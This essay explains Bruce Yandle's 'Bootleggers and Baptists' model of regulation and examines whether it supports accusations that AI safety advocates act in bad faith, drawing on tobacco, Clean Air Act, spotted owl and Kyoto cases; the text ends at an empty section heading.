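# The Baptists-and-bootleggers model and the charge of bad faith against AI safety advocates

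## What Yandle's model says

"Bootleggers and Baptists" is a model, published by the American economist Bruce Yandle in 1983, of why some regulations pass and stay in force. Yandle claims that lasting regulation tends to have two kinds of supporters: people who argue for it publicly on moral grounds (the Baptists) and people who gain money or market position from it (the bootleggers). The names come from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, but the model's Baptists need not be religious, nor its bootleggers have broken any law.

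In arguments over AI policy, both the people who use the model and the people who resent it treat it as a claim about who is lying. The usual targets are AI safety advocates, people who argue publicly for measures against severe harm from advanced AI. In August 2026, for example, President Trump's adviser David Sacks repeated the charge that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet (Fortune, 2026).

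### The puzzle of 1976

Yandle at first thought that regulators were bad at economics. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, his five-page article of 1983, lists some of the cases that had persuaded him. The government made carmakers install catalytic converters to cut exhaust emissions. The converters needed unleaded petrol, which cost more than leaded, so thrifty drivers filled up with leaded, ruined the converters and polluted more than they would have with a slightly modified engine. Regulators also ordered petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, though a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less money. Yandle and other academics concluded that somebody should teach the regulators supply and demand.

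In 1976 Yandle joined the president's Council on Wage and Price Stability to review rules that the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies were proposing. To his surprise, many of the regulators already knew quite a bit of economics. The industries that would have to follow the costly rules also did not always oppose them, and some of their representatives were afraid that Yandle and his colleagues would get rid of the rules. By his own account, he returned to his university considerably confused.

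There he dropped the assumption that regulators were trying and failing to keep society's costs down, and supposed instead that they were trying to make their own jobs easier. A uniform rule leaves a regulator fewer decisions to get wrong, is easier to enforce, and causes less trouble with legislators who have local industries and workers to think about. On this assumption, the equal cut at every stack no longer looks like a blunder. Yandle then argued that industry and labour want regulators to protect them from competition, new technology, and losses that threaten profits and jobs. A carefully designed rule can provide that protection while giving citizens the impression that it exists only for their benefit.

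Yandle introduces the Sunday-closing example here and gives it only three sentences, forty-three words in all, before moving to a new point with "Of course, this theory is not new." In the example, bootleggers and Baptists both support laws that shut bars and liquor stores on Sundays, and the Baptists lobby hard for them. Both groups gain, and regulators are content because such a law is easy to administer.

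Yandle names no state or statute in his original article, and he does not explain why the bootlegger gains. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that legal, taxed drink competed with the bootleggers' untaxed moonshine, so they were free of that competition on days without legal sales. Richard McKenzie, a former colleague of Yandle's, writes in Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle*, a 2020 volume of essays in Yandle's honour, that he went back to the original article and felt "short-changed" by how little it said. He decided that he must have picked up the details over coffee with Yandle. Yandle had grown up in Georgia, where people commonly talked about bootleggers in the woods backing the Baptist churches' campaigns against legal alcohol sales.

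Yandle's original example of the Baptists and bootleggers is local lore. It may well be true, but he offered it as an illustration and gave no evidence that any particular bootlegger had backed any particular law, so support for the model has to come from other examples.

### Why it takes both groups

Yandle set out the theory more fully sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). It holds that durable social regulation comes about when two different groups both demand it. ("Social" regulation covers health, safety and the environment, as opposed to older controls on prices and on who may enter a trade.) The Baptists endorse the rule loudly on moral grounds, which gives politicians a public justification for acting. The bootleggers, who Yandle says "are simply in it for the money," are much harder to see. They expect to profit from the restriction, and they spend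 some of the expected profit on the politics of getting it.

In Yandle's model, each group needs the other because politicians need something from both. Campaigns are expensive, and grateful bootleggers help pay for them. But a legislator can hardly tell voters that a bill exists to raise the price of a product and enrich its sellers. The Baptists provide a reason the legislator can give publicly, one that lets voters feel they are endorsing something decent.

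In 1999 Yandle wrote that a rule needs both groups ("It takes both"), but his cases support little more than the claim that a rule tends to need both. Most of them are rules that passed, picked out after the fact. To show that a rule needs both groups, one would also want to look at rules that failed and see which group was absent. Yandle later allowed for exceptions. His 2014 book on the theory, written with his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, sorts the dealings between the two groups into four strategies and, according to Art Carden's review for the Independent Institute, treats the 2008 bank rescue as the work of a bootlegger without a Baptist. Carden was not convinced, because he had met pensioners who defended the bailouts on the grounds that they had no time left to recover from a recession.

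The more useful part of the 1999 article explains that Baptists may care most about a broad principle, while a bootlegger's support usually depends on the details of the rule. In the case of the Sunday laws, a Baptist might happily support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays. A bootlegger would not, because that ban would hit his own customers. He wants the law to restrict the legal *sale* of alcohol without reducing demand for it.

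Yandle's best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977. Congress required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, costly equipment for cleaning the smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. If clean air had been the only goal, Congress could have limited emissions and let each station decide how to comply, and many would have bought low-sulphur coal from the western states. Because every new station had to pay for a scrubber anyway, that coal lost much of its advantage. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal and most environmental groups celebrated the law, though western miners and electricity customers had no reason to.

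In *Bootleggers & Baptists*, Susan Dudley (2018) recalls a similar case from her early years working on waste rules for the government in the 1980s. A trade association of waste-treatment companies kept lobbying for the strictest possible standards, and the press treated it as "the good industry". The association wanted a complete ban on putting untreated hazardous waste in the ground. A standard based on actual risk would have let some waste go untreated, and its members earned nothing from untreated waste. Environmentalists wanted the ban too, and the agency issued it. According to Dudley, legislators and reporters rarely mentioned that the companies stood to gain directly.

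Cases like these led Yandle to list signs that both groups are at work: rules that prescribe a particular technology, rules that are tougher on new plants than on old ones, and "grandfather clauses", which exempt existing businesses. A restriction can also benefit some companies without any of these features. When courts and agencies closed millions of acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to protect the northern spotted owl, timber prices rose sharply. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which still had plenty of its own land to log, earned $86.6 million in a single quarter, 81 percent more than a year earlier.

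Yandle adds, in a single sentence, that bootleggers can rely on Baptists to monitor enforcement, and he calls this important. A Sunday ban doesn't help a bootlegger if the bars quietly stay open, and he is badly placed to complain to the sheriff. The Baptists will complain without his having to pay them. In the environmental cases, campaigners monitor enforcement by suing. They find it easier to sue over a technical breach of a federal statute than to prove damage in an ordinary court, and their lawsuits also help enforce the rule for the firms that profit from it. This partly explains why such rules last, which lobbying and votes alone would not explain.

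### A footnote to Stigler and Peltzman

Three terms from the economics of regulation turn up constantly around this model, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

*Rent-seeking* is using politics to gain income without producing more of value. In a passage that Econlib (2011) quotes, Yandle complained that firms often profit far more from lobbying Congress than from struggling in laboratories and shops to win customers.

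*Regulatory capture* is the steering of rules or regulators towards the interests of the regulated industry. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the term in much this sense, to mean that industry co-opts the AI regulatory regime so that private welfare comes before public welfare. They also consider industry participation an important part of policymaking, so a company's participation alone does not amount to capture.

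*Raising rivals' costs* means gaining an advantage from a rule that burdens competitors more than oneself. The firm that gains may also pay. A rule that costs every company ten million dollars a year can put a start-up out of business while a large company absorbs the expense. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged this effect in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media. He said that a larger company like Facebook "inherently just has the resources" to comply with more rules, and that a smaller one just getting started might find it harder, as Nick Gillespie reports in Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026).

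The theory behind Yandle's model is older than his article. In 1971 George Stigler attacked the assumption, once common among economists, that governments regulate to correct market failures. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* explains that Stigler treated regulation as a product like any other. The state has the power to coerce, which no private citizen has, and industries try to buy the use of it with campaign money, jobs and votes. They would rather have a barrier against new competitors than a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would claim a share of it. They often get their way because a few firms with a great deal at stake will organise, while millions of voters who each lose a little have no reason to read the bill.

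Sam Peltzman amended Stigler's theory in 1976. In his version, the regulator faces consumers as well as the industry and looks for the outcome that wins the most support overall, so no single group gets everything it wants. In ProMarket (2021), Peltzman judged that Stigler's theory has endured in its attention to organised interests and in the great weight it gives to the industry's interest in how regulation works in practice.

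Dudley points out that Stigler's theory treats regulation as a way of moving money to a small group but doesn't explain why the politicians who supply it so often talk about the public interest. Yandle addresses this gap with what he modestly calls a "footnote" to Stigler and Peltzman. He argues that public-interest arguments can help a special interest get its rule, and that without them the money might not be enough.

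Yandle's model also inherits a weakness from Stigler. Carrigan and Coglianese object that Stigler assumed, without establishing it, that private interests conflict with the public interest, when a rule can sometimes serve both. The same objection applies to Yandle's cases. Finding a bootlegger behind a rule is a good reason to read its details closely, but one has to look at the rule's effects to judge whether it does more harm than good.

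### What the model is for

People who apply the model to AI usually treat safety advocates as the Baptists and the established AI companies as the bootleggers. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance of AI over public regulation, does so, as did the investor Marc Andreessen in a widely read 2023 essay. Some people are treated as both. A writer in Reason, for example, said that the "Baptist" appeal made by Sam Altman of OpenAI also marked him as a potential bootlegger.

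Most of Yandle's 1983 article is about when regulatory reform is possible, and he did not build the model to tell honest people from dishonest ones. He treats existing rules as the settlement of an expensive political struggle, which holds until something changes what the parties want or can get. New technology can do that. After microwave and satellite links overtook AT&T's wires, the company came to see more room for growth in the markets that regulation kept it out of than in its existing one. Rising energy prices and population shifts helped to undo the old regulation of trucking. Voters may also learn that a rule costs them more than it gives them. Yandle does not list a change in anyone's honesty among the causes. If the Baptists' public case persuades enough voters and the bootleggers still profit, the model predicts that the rule will survive, whatever either group privately believes.

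## Are the Baptists sincere in the model?

Readers often assume that Yandle's Baptists are sincere. After Yandle explained the theory on a podcast, a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2007) described the two groups as "the selfish and altruistic". Yandle's own texts differ on this point. In 1983 he wrote nothing about what the Baptists believe. In 2008 he and three co-authors called them sincere, and in 2014 he and his grandson used wording that leaves the question open.

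### What sincerity is

Sincerity here means believing what one publicly says. A Baptist who tells the legislature that Sunday drinking ruins families is sincere if he thinks it does. People often confuse sincerity with being right, being well informed, being unpaid or having nothing to gain, but a campaigner can be sincere without any of these.

An AI safety advocate who expects a catastrophe by 2030 is not lying when she says so, even if she turns out to be wrong. A man who campaigns against a chemical plant next door may truly fear the fumes, even though his house will be worth more if he wins. Pay doesn't show whether someone is sincere either, since a preacher can believe the sermons he is paid to give and an unpaid volunteer can lie.

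Whether the Baptists are well informed matters most for Yandle's story, because they may not know whom they are helping. In Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014), Yandle's grandson and co-author Adam Smith set the story in the 1920s, when Prohibition pushed up the price of illegal liquor. Smith said the Baptists were "kind of oblivious" to the bootleggers' good fortune. Boudreaux and Meiners add that Baptists may not fully understand the complicated rules they celebrate.

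In the same interview, Smith complained of "the bad work Baptists are doing" in creating openings for well-connected companies. He also said that they had convinced the public that environmental and safety rules serve the public interest, which he thinks is untrue because many groups profit from those rules. But he did not accuse the Baptists of lying, and a person can do harm and spread a falsehood while sincerely believing it.

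### What Yandle wrote, 1983 to 2014

The original article does not support the claim that Baptists are sincere by definition. Yandle has them lobby for Sunday closing but does not say what they gain or whether they believe their own case. This is a little odd, because he gave everyone else a motive. Perhaps he thought it was obvious why a Baptist church disliked saloons.

In 1999 Yandle described the Baptists' public message and said outright that the bootleggers' motive was money, but he did not say what motivated the Baptists. He did joke that some bootleggers had turned up "in Baptist costumes", which would make little sense unless at least some Baptists were genuine.

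He was more direct in a radio interview with Carolina Journal, a North Carolina news outlet. He said Baptists love laws that close liquor stores on Sunday because they want people to drink less. They give the same reason in public, so by his account their real motive matches their stated one.

The clearest statement is in *Bootleggers, Baptists & Televangelists*, a law review article on tobacco. Yandle, Rotondi and colleagues (2008) write that the Baptists in the Sunday-closing story act from "a sincere desire to advance a public policy they believe will improve overall welfare".

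In the same article, Yandle and colleagues use a separate word, "televangelists", for people who preach without believing, which suggests that "Baptist" doesn't cover them. The word comes from the television preachers who have a reputation for getting rich on their viewers' donations. A televangelist talks like a Baptist, but his "faith is weak". The article applies the term to the American state attorneys general and private lawyers who sued the big cigarette companies in the 1990s. Most of the states settled in 1998 in a deal that Yandle values at $206 billion. The lawyers denounced tobacco as fiercely as any health charity, but in the article's account, the private lawyers, who collected more than $11 billion in fees, were after money, and the attorneys general often wanted higher office.

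Even so, Yandle and his co-authors do not idealize the Baptists in the tobacco story, who include regulators who wanted more authority over tobacco as well as the American Cancer Society and the American Lung Association. In a footnote, they grant that the charities may have laudable motives but object that the charities want to use government power "for their own ends". They explain in the same note that they regard smoking as an individual's own choice. They disapprove of what the charities want from government, which is different from saying that the charities don't believe in it.

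The 2014 book is less clear on this question. According to a review in Carolina Journal, Smith and Yandle describe Baptists as groups "driven by an avowed higher moral purpose" or by a desire to serve the public interest. People can avow a purpose they don't have, but "driven by" suggests that the purpose does motivate them. The phrase is therefore weak evidence for either a critic or a defender of the Baptists.

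The book's account of what motivates Baptists is partly evolutionary. According to Art Carden's review for the Independent Institute, humans evolved to join together in something larger than themselves because doing so helped them survive, and the groups they form sometimes help bootleggers "unwittingly". This theory fits people who believe in their causes. Smith and Yandle then turn to voters, who have little reason to study a policy closely. The moral case for a rule therefore only has to be "a credible appeal to sympathy" that the public finds trustworthy. A skilled fraud could make such an appeal, and Carden counts among the Baptists some fake grassroots groups that special interests have set up.

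In the model, a "Baptist" is anyone who publicly argues for a rule on moral grounds. Yandle usually expects Baptists to believe what they say, but someone who didn't would still count as one.

### Why believers are more useful

The model also gives a reason to expect sincere Baptists. Yandle never lays it out as a formal argument, but the pieces are in his work, and they fit together roughly like this:

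1. A rule needs a moral case that voters will accept.
2. Voters rarely check the case for themselves, so a lot depends on whether they trust the people making it.
3. People who believe what they say are easier to trust.
4. Somebody has to keep an eye on enforcement after the law passes, and believers will do it without pay.

A bootlegger therefore does better with sincere Baptists than with fake ones.

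The tobacco story is good evidence for the first step. By 1998 four companies made more than 97 percent of American cigarettes, and they had money, lobbyists and decades of experience in Washington. But the public had learned that cigarette makers had concealed details of the health risks, and nobody would accept a moral argument from them. Yandle and colleagues write that the companies were "in dire need" of public-interest groups to fight for them.

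Yandle illustrates the second step with the smokers who paid for the settlement. He told Carolina Journal that the companies doubled their prices after the deal, but that the average smoker could not have answered a question about the negotiations and had no way of connecting them to the price of a packet. He calls such smokers "rationally ignorant" because following the details would take them a good deal of effort and change nothing.

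The third step is the weakest. A bootlegger needs an ally with a good reputation, and a respected liar keeps his reputation until somebody catches him. It seems plausible that believers are more convincing on average, if only because they don't have to say one thing in public and another at home. But Yandle and his co-authors assume this without testing it.

The fourth step holds up better, since a hired campaigner has no reason to go on checking the bars once the cheques stop coming.

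Sincere allies can also be a nuisance to a bootlegger, because they care about results. Andrew Morriss, who co-wrote the tobacco article, describes an example in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Televangelists* (2008). In 1997 the four largest cigarette companies agreed to pay the states $10 billion up front and $15 billion a year afterward, and to accept limited regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in return for immunity from future private lawsuits. The health campaigners were furious and fought to toughen the terms. The deal then collapsed in Washington, though Morriss puts more of the blame on federal politicians who felt it gave them too little money and glory.

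David Kessler, who ran the FDA, was even less convenient for bootleggers because he wanted to restructure the whole tobacco industry. Morriss describes his zeal as an obstacle to the usual kind of coalition. The ideal Baptists for a bootlegger therefore believe passionately in the principle but don't check the details of the rules.

An obvious objection is that a convincing pretence of sincerity would work just as well. Richard McKenzie makes a related point about ordinary markets in Boudreaux and Meiners's volume, borrowing it from the economist Philip Wicksteed. A shop sells the same sweater to a customer who will wear it and to one who will give it to a homeless person. Politics might work the same way. A legislator needs a moral argument that voters will accept, and whether the person who supplied it believes it makes no difference to the vote.

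The televangelists are the best case for this objection. They "mouthed the pieties of the Baptists", as Morriss puts it, but cared less about public health and so were free to bargain it away. He thinks this flexibility made a settlement possible. After the 1997 deal failed, the lawyers and the companies settled with the states instead. According to Yandle and colleagues, that settlement turned the cigarette makers into a cartel and made them more profitable, so on this account the bootleggers benefited greatly from allies who barely believed what they were saying.

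One can reply that pretence is expensive and may be exposed. The tobacco lawyers were expensive, and one of them revealed the motive behind the supposed crusade when he admitted, "It's all about the money." Exposure had already hurt the cigarette companies, when whistleblowers and lawsuits made their internal documents public. Yandle and his co-authors also maintain that televangelists cannot succeed without the tacit approval of real Baptists. If so, even a successful pretence depends on the reputation of sincere people.

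This reply is only partly successful. The companies' secrets took decades to come out, and the lawyer's frankness did not undo the settlement. Still, believers tend to cost less and keep watching for longer, so a bootlegger will often be glad to have them. That is a mild reason to expect Baptists in general to be sincere, but it does not help decide whether a particular campaigner is.

### Whether a reward spoils the belief

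Yandle's model belongs to public choice, a branch of economics that assumes voters, officials and politicians pursue their own interests in politics much as they do when shopping. On this view, a Baptist with purely moral motives seems doubtful, because campaigners also benefit from campaigning. Some draw a salary, some gain standing among their friends, and most presumably enjoy being on the side of good.

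Yandle and colleagues report the public-choice finding that regulatory agencies push their own missions harder than politicians with broader duties do. A highway department wants roads, and an education department wants to spend money on schools. The legal scholars they cite for this describe conscientious employees who carry a single goal too far, and agencies that attract people who already believe in the mission. Such officials want a bigger agency and also think the country needs one.

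Lee takes the public-choice view of Baptists furthest. He defines them as people who want a regulation for the "emotional satisfaction" of pursuing goals that they regard as noble. He adds anger as a motive, which he says the usual account leaves out. He suspects that many of the original Baptists were angry that anyone sold alcohol on a Sunday, and he mentions wives with drunken husbands. The leaders of a campaign have to limit their anger because it could waste what influence they have. Voters don't have to limit theirs, because one vote among millions has practically no chance of deciding an election, and so they lose nothing by using it to express anger.

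Economists call this expressive voting, meaning that people vote to express what they feel, as they might cheer at a match, and not because they expect to change the result. Lee refers readers to *Democracy and Decision* (1993), by Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, which Yandle also included in the reading list attached to his 1999 article. In that article, Yandle offers a gentler version of the same idea when he writes about voters who like to feel decent.

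Lee's example is the laws against "price gouging", or charging very high prices after a disaster. He doubts that local merchants gain much from these laws, and he thinks politicians would pass them without any organised moral campaign, because voters detest price gougers and would punish anyone who went easy on them. Lee calls the morality behind these laws "uninformed", but he does not call it fake. Voters who bear no consequences for a mistaken vote have little reason to check their facts, so expressive voting should produce many sincere mistakes. For the same reason, a vote for a noble cause is weak evidence of what the voter would give up for it, though the voter can still sincerely believe in it.

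Lee also observes in a footnote that voters often convince themselves that their hostility is a noble stand against evil. Those who do are fooling themselves, but they are sincere because they believe what they say. Self-interest can distort a belief in the same way. That is a good reason to check the belief carefully, but it doesn't show that the person is insincere.

The Baptists' emotional reward depends on their belief in the cause. McKenzie quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith on why people care about the happiness of others even though they get nothing from it "except the pleasure of seeing it". Somebody who didn't care would not get that pleasure, and a campaigner who thought Sunday drinking harmless would feel no moral satisfaction when the bars closed. Lee's definition assumes sincerity, even though it sounds cynical, because the satisfaction he describes goes to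 people who regard their own goals as noble.

Yandle applied much the same idea to his own side. Near the end of the 1983 article, he described "yet another interest group", people who get "special satisfaction" from making regulation more efficient. He meant reformers, researchers and economists, a group that plainly included him, and he was not suggesting that they only pretended to care about efficiency.

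A fraud can collect money and status, so it helps to look at what people do when their reward and their belief conflict. In the 1950s the leaders of the American Cancer Society hesitated to condemn smoking, according to a history of the tobacco industry that Yandle and colleagues quote. Millions of the society's donors smoked, and the tobacco companies had influence over the media that gave it free publicity. In January 1960 the society decided to condemn smoking anyway. If Morriss is right about the tobacco lawyers, they faced a similar choice and took the money. Executives who would profit from a rule they believe in are harder to judge, because their reward and their belief rarely conflict.

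Counting every reward as profit would avoid the difficulty, but it would also turn every Baptist into a bootlegger, because pride and a clear conscience are rewards too. In his review for the Independent Institute, Carden reasonably asks for more attention to bootleggers who want status or power, such as people who lobby for a new stadium in the hope of seeing their names on the cornerstone. But the model needs two kinds of supporter, and Yandle's distinction between them only works if the bootlegger's gain is something narrower, such as money or market position.

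On that narrower reading, Yandle doesn't need to deny that Baptists are sincere, and he never does. He usually assumes that they are, but allows that some aren't. To show that a campaigner is lying, a critic needs evidence about that campaigner, such as a private remark that contradicts the public one.

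## Coordination, from no contact to open alliance

A critic may accept that campaigners believe what they say and still accuse them of working secretly with the companies that profit. Yandle's vocabulary encourages this accusation. He and his co-authors have called bootleggers and Baptists a coalition, an alliance and a collaboration, words that suggest the two groups meet to coordinate, though in most of his examples they don't.

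### From alignment to conspiracy

Suppose that a company makes filters for factory chimneys, and that a group of parents wants the government to require such filters. The company and the parents might have any of these relationships:

- *Tacit alignment:* They push for the same rule without agreement, contact or payment. The company may have followed the parents' campaign closely, and the parents may never have heard of the company.
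- *Cooperation:* They knowingly help each other. The company might donate to the campaign, or the two might send legislators a joint letter. They can do all of this in public.
- *Collusion:* They privately agree to gain at other people's expense. The parents' leaders might promise to back a standard that only this company's filter can meet, in return for a donation. They keep the deal quiet but don't have to say anything false.
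- *Conspiracy:* They secretly agree to reach a shared end by deceiving others, for example by publishing test results that both know to be invented.

The boundary between collusion and conspiracy is unclear, because people who keep quiet about a deal can mislead the public without lying. Tacit alignment is easier to distinguish from both because it involves no agreement. Evidence that the company will profit from the rule fits all four descriptions, so it can't show which is true.

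In their 2008 article on tobacco, Yandle and colleagues describe tacit alignment, an "invisible coalition of non-allies". They argue that the Baptists' opposition to alcohol rules out an explicit alliance with people who sell it. In his review for the Independent Institute, Carden expects real Baptist preachers to recoil at the idea that they are in cahoots with bootleggers. He adds that Smith and Yandle do not propose that the two groups work together.

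Yandle was less careful in an article on electronic cigarettes that he wrote with three others. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and E-Cigs* (Adler, Meiners and colleagues, 2015) calls the arrangement "collusion, intentional or not", although collusion normally implies intent. The abstract of the same article, which a law school catalogues as *Bootleggers, Baptists, and E-Cigarettes* (2015), uses the safer phrase "not necessarily working together".

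The two groups may still be in contact. Lee calls the alliance "often implicit and sometimes explicit", and Adam Smith told Rick Reviews Books that today's unlikely allies are increasingly "recognizing one another and coming together".

### Smith and Yandle's four strategies

Smith and Yandle's 2014 book describes four ways in which the two groups can interact.

In the covert strategy, a bootlegger adopts a Baptist's language. Brian Sloboda, who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Economic Insight* in 2017, gives the example of an industry that wants fewer imports and says it is protecting consumers from shoddy foreign goods. Consumers end up with less competition and higher prices. The industry hides its real reason from the public and pays for its own lobbying, and there may be no Baptists involved.

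Reviewers disagree about the non-cooperative strategy. Carolina Journal and its publisher, the John Locke Foundation, describe it as bootleggers and Baptists pursuing similar ends without working together. Sloboda instead describes a split within one group, with one side allying itself with the other group. In his example, firms with a new technology join a Baptist group against the harm that older firms still cause. The two accounts are compatible if the new firms merely take the same side as the campaigners, but not if they make a deal with them. The name "non-cooperative" suggests that there is no deal and the alignment is tacit. In that case, the firms probably know about the campaigners, the campaigners may know nothing about the firms, and nobody has to pay or deceive anyone.

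In the cooperative strategy, bootleggers support Baptist groups directly, usually with money, and both sides know about each other. During the debate over the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, Walmart gave a large donation to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and signed a letter with it and a large trade union. Carden mentions that the law might have raised costs for Walmart's rivals. Anyone who reads a signed letter can see who is allied with whom, but a hidden donation could mislead people about this.

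Horpedahl, in *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, found an almost literal example in campaigners' required public disclosure reports on county votes to legalise alcohol sales in Arkansas. Liquor stores in neighbouring counties, where alcohol sales were already legal, formed coalitions with churches. The stores provided most of the money, and the churches mainly helped in other ways. So Yandle and his co-authors were too quick to rule out an explicit alliance.

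The coordinated strategy needs a third party, usually a politician, to bring the groups together. In Sloboda's example, President Clinton united the housing industry and home-ownership activists to press for changes in lending standards. The politician knows what each group wants and can reward the bootleggers through the terms of the law. Sloboda treats the Affordable Care Act as a case of cooperation, while Carolina Journal treats it as coordination. Carolina Journal's reading has better support, because it quotes Smith and Yandle's claim that Obama kept reshaping the plan to win over bootleggers "even while heaping public scorn" on big business. If that is right, any deceit was mostly the president's. But both labels may apply, since Walmart could support a think tank while the president bargained with the industry.

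The four strategies do not form a scale of guilt. The covert strategy can involve a good deal of deceit without any contact between the two groups, while open cooperation involves plenty of contact and perhaps no deceit.

### When it pays to fund the campaign

A firm can benefit from a moral campaign without contacting anyone or spending anything. Suppose a rule would be worth $100 million to the firm and has a 10% chance of passing, so its expected value to the firm is $10 million. If a moral campaign raises that chance to 40%, the expected value rises by $30 million, to $40 million.

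Whether the firm should also fund the campaign depends on what the money would change. If the campaigners would otherwise give up for lack of money, the firm gains by paying them any amount under 30. If they would carry on regardless, the firm already has its 30, and a donation is worth only what it adds. Because the rule is worth 100, each percentage point added to its chance of passing is worth 1, so a donation of 5 is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than five points.

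Usually the first donation helps more than the tenth. Suppose that a donation of *d* raises the chance of passing from 40% to 40 + 4√*d* percent. The firm then expects 40 + 4√*d* − *d* after paying for the donation:

| Donation | Chance that the rule passes | Expected value minus donation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40 |
| 1 | 44% | 43 |
| 4 | 48% | 44 |
| 9 | 52% | 43 |
| 16 | 56% | 40 |

The firm does best by donating 4. If ten equal firms shared the benefit, the rule would be worth only 10 to each. A firm deciding alone would then donate 0.04 and would rather let the others pay.

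The campaigners' beliefs don't appear in this calculation. The firm has no reason to change their minds, because it is paying for views they already hold, and they may not know who gave the money. The donation can still distort the debate. If the firm gives only to campaigners whose preferred version of the rule happens to suit it, those campaigners will drown out the others without anyone having changed their mind.

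In 2015 Adler, Yandle and colleagues disclosed that NJOY, a large e-cigarette maker, had paid them for a study of the e-cigarette market, and said that the company had not controlled their conclusions. Their article criticised strict rules for e-cigarettes. Yandle had been criticising regulations of this kind since 1983, so NJOY may well have paid for opinions he already had.

In *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, Shogren (1990) analyzes the problem formally and finds that a bootlegger's best subsidy to the Baptists, whom he describes as "public-interest minded", is above zero unless certain conditions hold. In the invented example, the best donation would fall to zero if the first unit of money bought less than one percentage point, or if news of the donation would hurt the campaign more than the money helped. Yandle joked in 1999 that an economist had given his theory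 "some stature" by turning it into a mathematical model. He presumably meant Shogren, whose paper is on Yandle's reading list.

Shogren argues that the subsidy gives the bootlegger a "moral smoke screen". A tally of firms' lobbying spending would miss the donation of 4, because the donation looks like support for a good cause. Shogren therefore thinks that estimates of rent-seeking may be too low. One could also make the opposite mistake and count a whole campaign as rent-seeking because a firm paid for part of it. His result concerns a firm's incentives, so a critic still has to find out whether a particular firm acted on them.

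### Scrubbers, an owl and Kyoto

The 1977 scrubber requirement looks like tacit alignment. Yandle does not report that the eastern coal interests and environmental groups that welcomed it ever paid or consulted each other, though he may have left out some contacts because the article is short. A letter in which environmental lobbyists promised to back scrubbers in return for the coal industry's help would make this a case of cooperation or collusion. But in Yandle's account each group had its own reason to want the law, so both could have supported it without such a deal.

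The spotted owl case is similar, although the company took a more active part. Yandle quotes a 1992 *Wall Street Journal* story reporting that Weyerhaeuser had restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with rules protecting the owl, while the rules had closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. The company's quarterly profit rose by about $39 million. Yandle adds that Weyerhaeuser employed biologists to search for owl habitat, though not on its own timberland. In this account, the company paid scientists rather than campaigners. If the owls they reported were really there, the biologists told the truth, even though their employer profited from it.

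The politics around the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to cut industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, were less innocent. In 1998 members of Congress from oil-producing states tried to end a federal subsidy of 5.4 cents a gallon for corn ethanol. The National Corn Growers Association and another industry group marked Earth Day by pointing out that ethanol was good for the climate. The agriculture secretary agreed, and the subsidy survived.

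Yandle notes in the Hoover Digest that Congress originally justified the subsidy as a way to make the country self-sufficient in energy, and that one company, Archer-Daniels-Midland, received half of the $600 million it cost each year. The growers kept their demand but changed the reason for it, which suggests that they didn't want the subsidy for the sake of the climate. This fits the covert strategy. Yandle describes the growers working with another trade association, but doesn't describe any environmental group taking part.

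Enron sold natural gas, which the Kyoto climate treaty would favour over coal, and set up a renewable-energy division in 1997. Its head endorsed President Clinton's climate plan, which included $3.6 billion in tax credits for renewable energy and related technologies. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Enron and the Environmental Movement* (2002) says that Enron made millions of dollars in campaign contributions in the 1990s, apparently in part to win support for the treaty. The company hoped to run a worldwide market in permits to emit carbon dioxide. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Outside View* quotes internal Enron documents from before the Kyoto meeting about ensuring there would be a treaty.

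Both organisations are hostile to this kind of regulation, but documents and payments are better evidence than a shared interest. They show that Enron knew what it stood to gain and gave money to politicians, but not what environmentalists knew. *Bland langare och baptister*, a Swedish article about Enron by Ericson, says that the company supported the environmental movement and that the movement praised the company. If that support included money, Enron was also using the cooperative strategy. Showing that the environmentalists were part of a secret plan would require evidence of what they knew and agreed to.

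In June 1998 Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed the Kyoto Protocol. A spokeswoman for Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, was delighted that Shell had "bowed to public pressure". Yandle thinks Shell was looking forward to selling more natural gas, and its chairman did talk about developing the gas industry in countries with large coal reserves. The spokeswoman may have been wrong about Shell's motives, but if she believed public pressure had forced the company to leave, she did not see it as a secret partner.

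### Tobacco companies at the table

According to Adler and colleagues, several state attorneys general, private lawyers and cigarette companies' attorneys met in secret to negotiate the 1998 tobacco settlement. This is close to collusion as defined above, because smokers paid for the deal and its terms protected the big companies from cheaper newcomers. But the negotiators then published the agreement. Adler and colleagues also describe the talks as involving the lawyers and officials whom Yandle calls televangelists, and do not mention the health charities taking part.

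Adler and colleagues went on to argue that a coalition of health groups, tobacco companies, makers of nicotine gum and patches, and state governments favoured strict rules for e-cigarettes. They note that Altria, which owns the largest American cigarette maker, asked the FDA to regulate every tobacco product it did not yet regulate, and that R. J. Reynolds asked it to ban refillable devices.

A reply in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *E-Cigarette Regulation* called this an interesting hypothesis "or, to some, an interesting conspiracy theory". The most expensive requirement, that companies get FDA approval before selling a new product, came from a 2009 tobacco law. At the time, the FDA was trying to regulate e-cigarettes as drugs or medical devices, and a court later directed it to use the tobacco law instead. The reply concedes that Altria and health groups had negotiated over the 2009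 law, each for its own reasons. It also says that, apart from comments on child safety, no tobacco company was known to have supported FDA regulation of e-cigarettes, which is hard to reconcile with Altria's request.

The reply is more convincing on timing. Altria and the health groups did work together in 2009, but that is poor evidence that they planned together against a product the law's supporters apparently did not have in mind.

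### Grease and costumes

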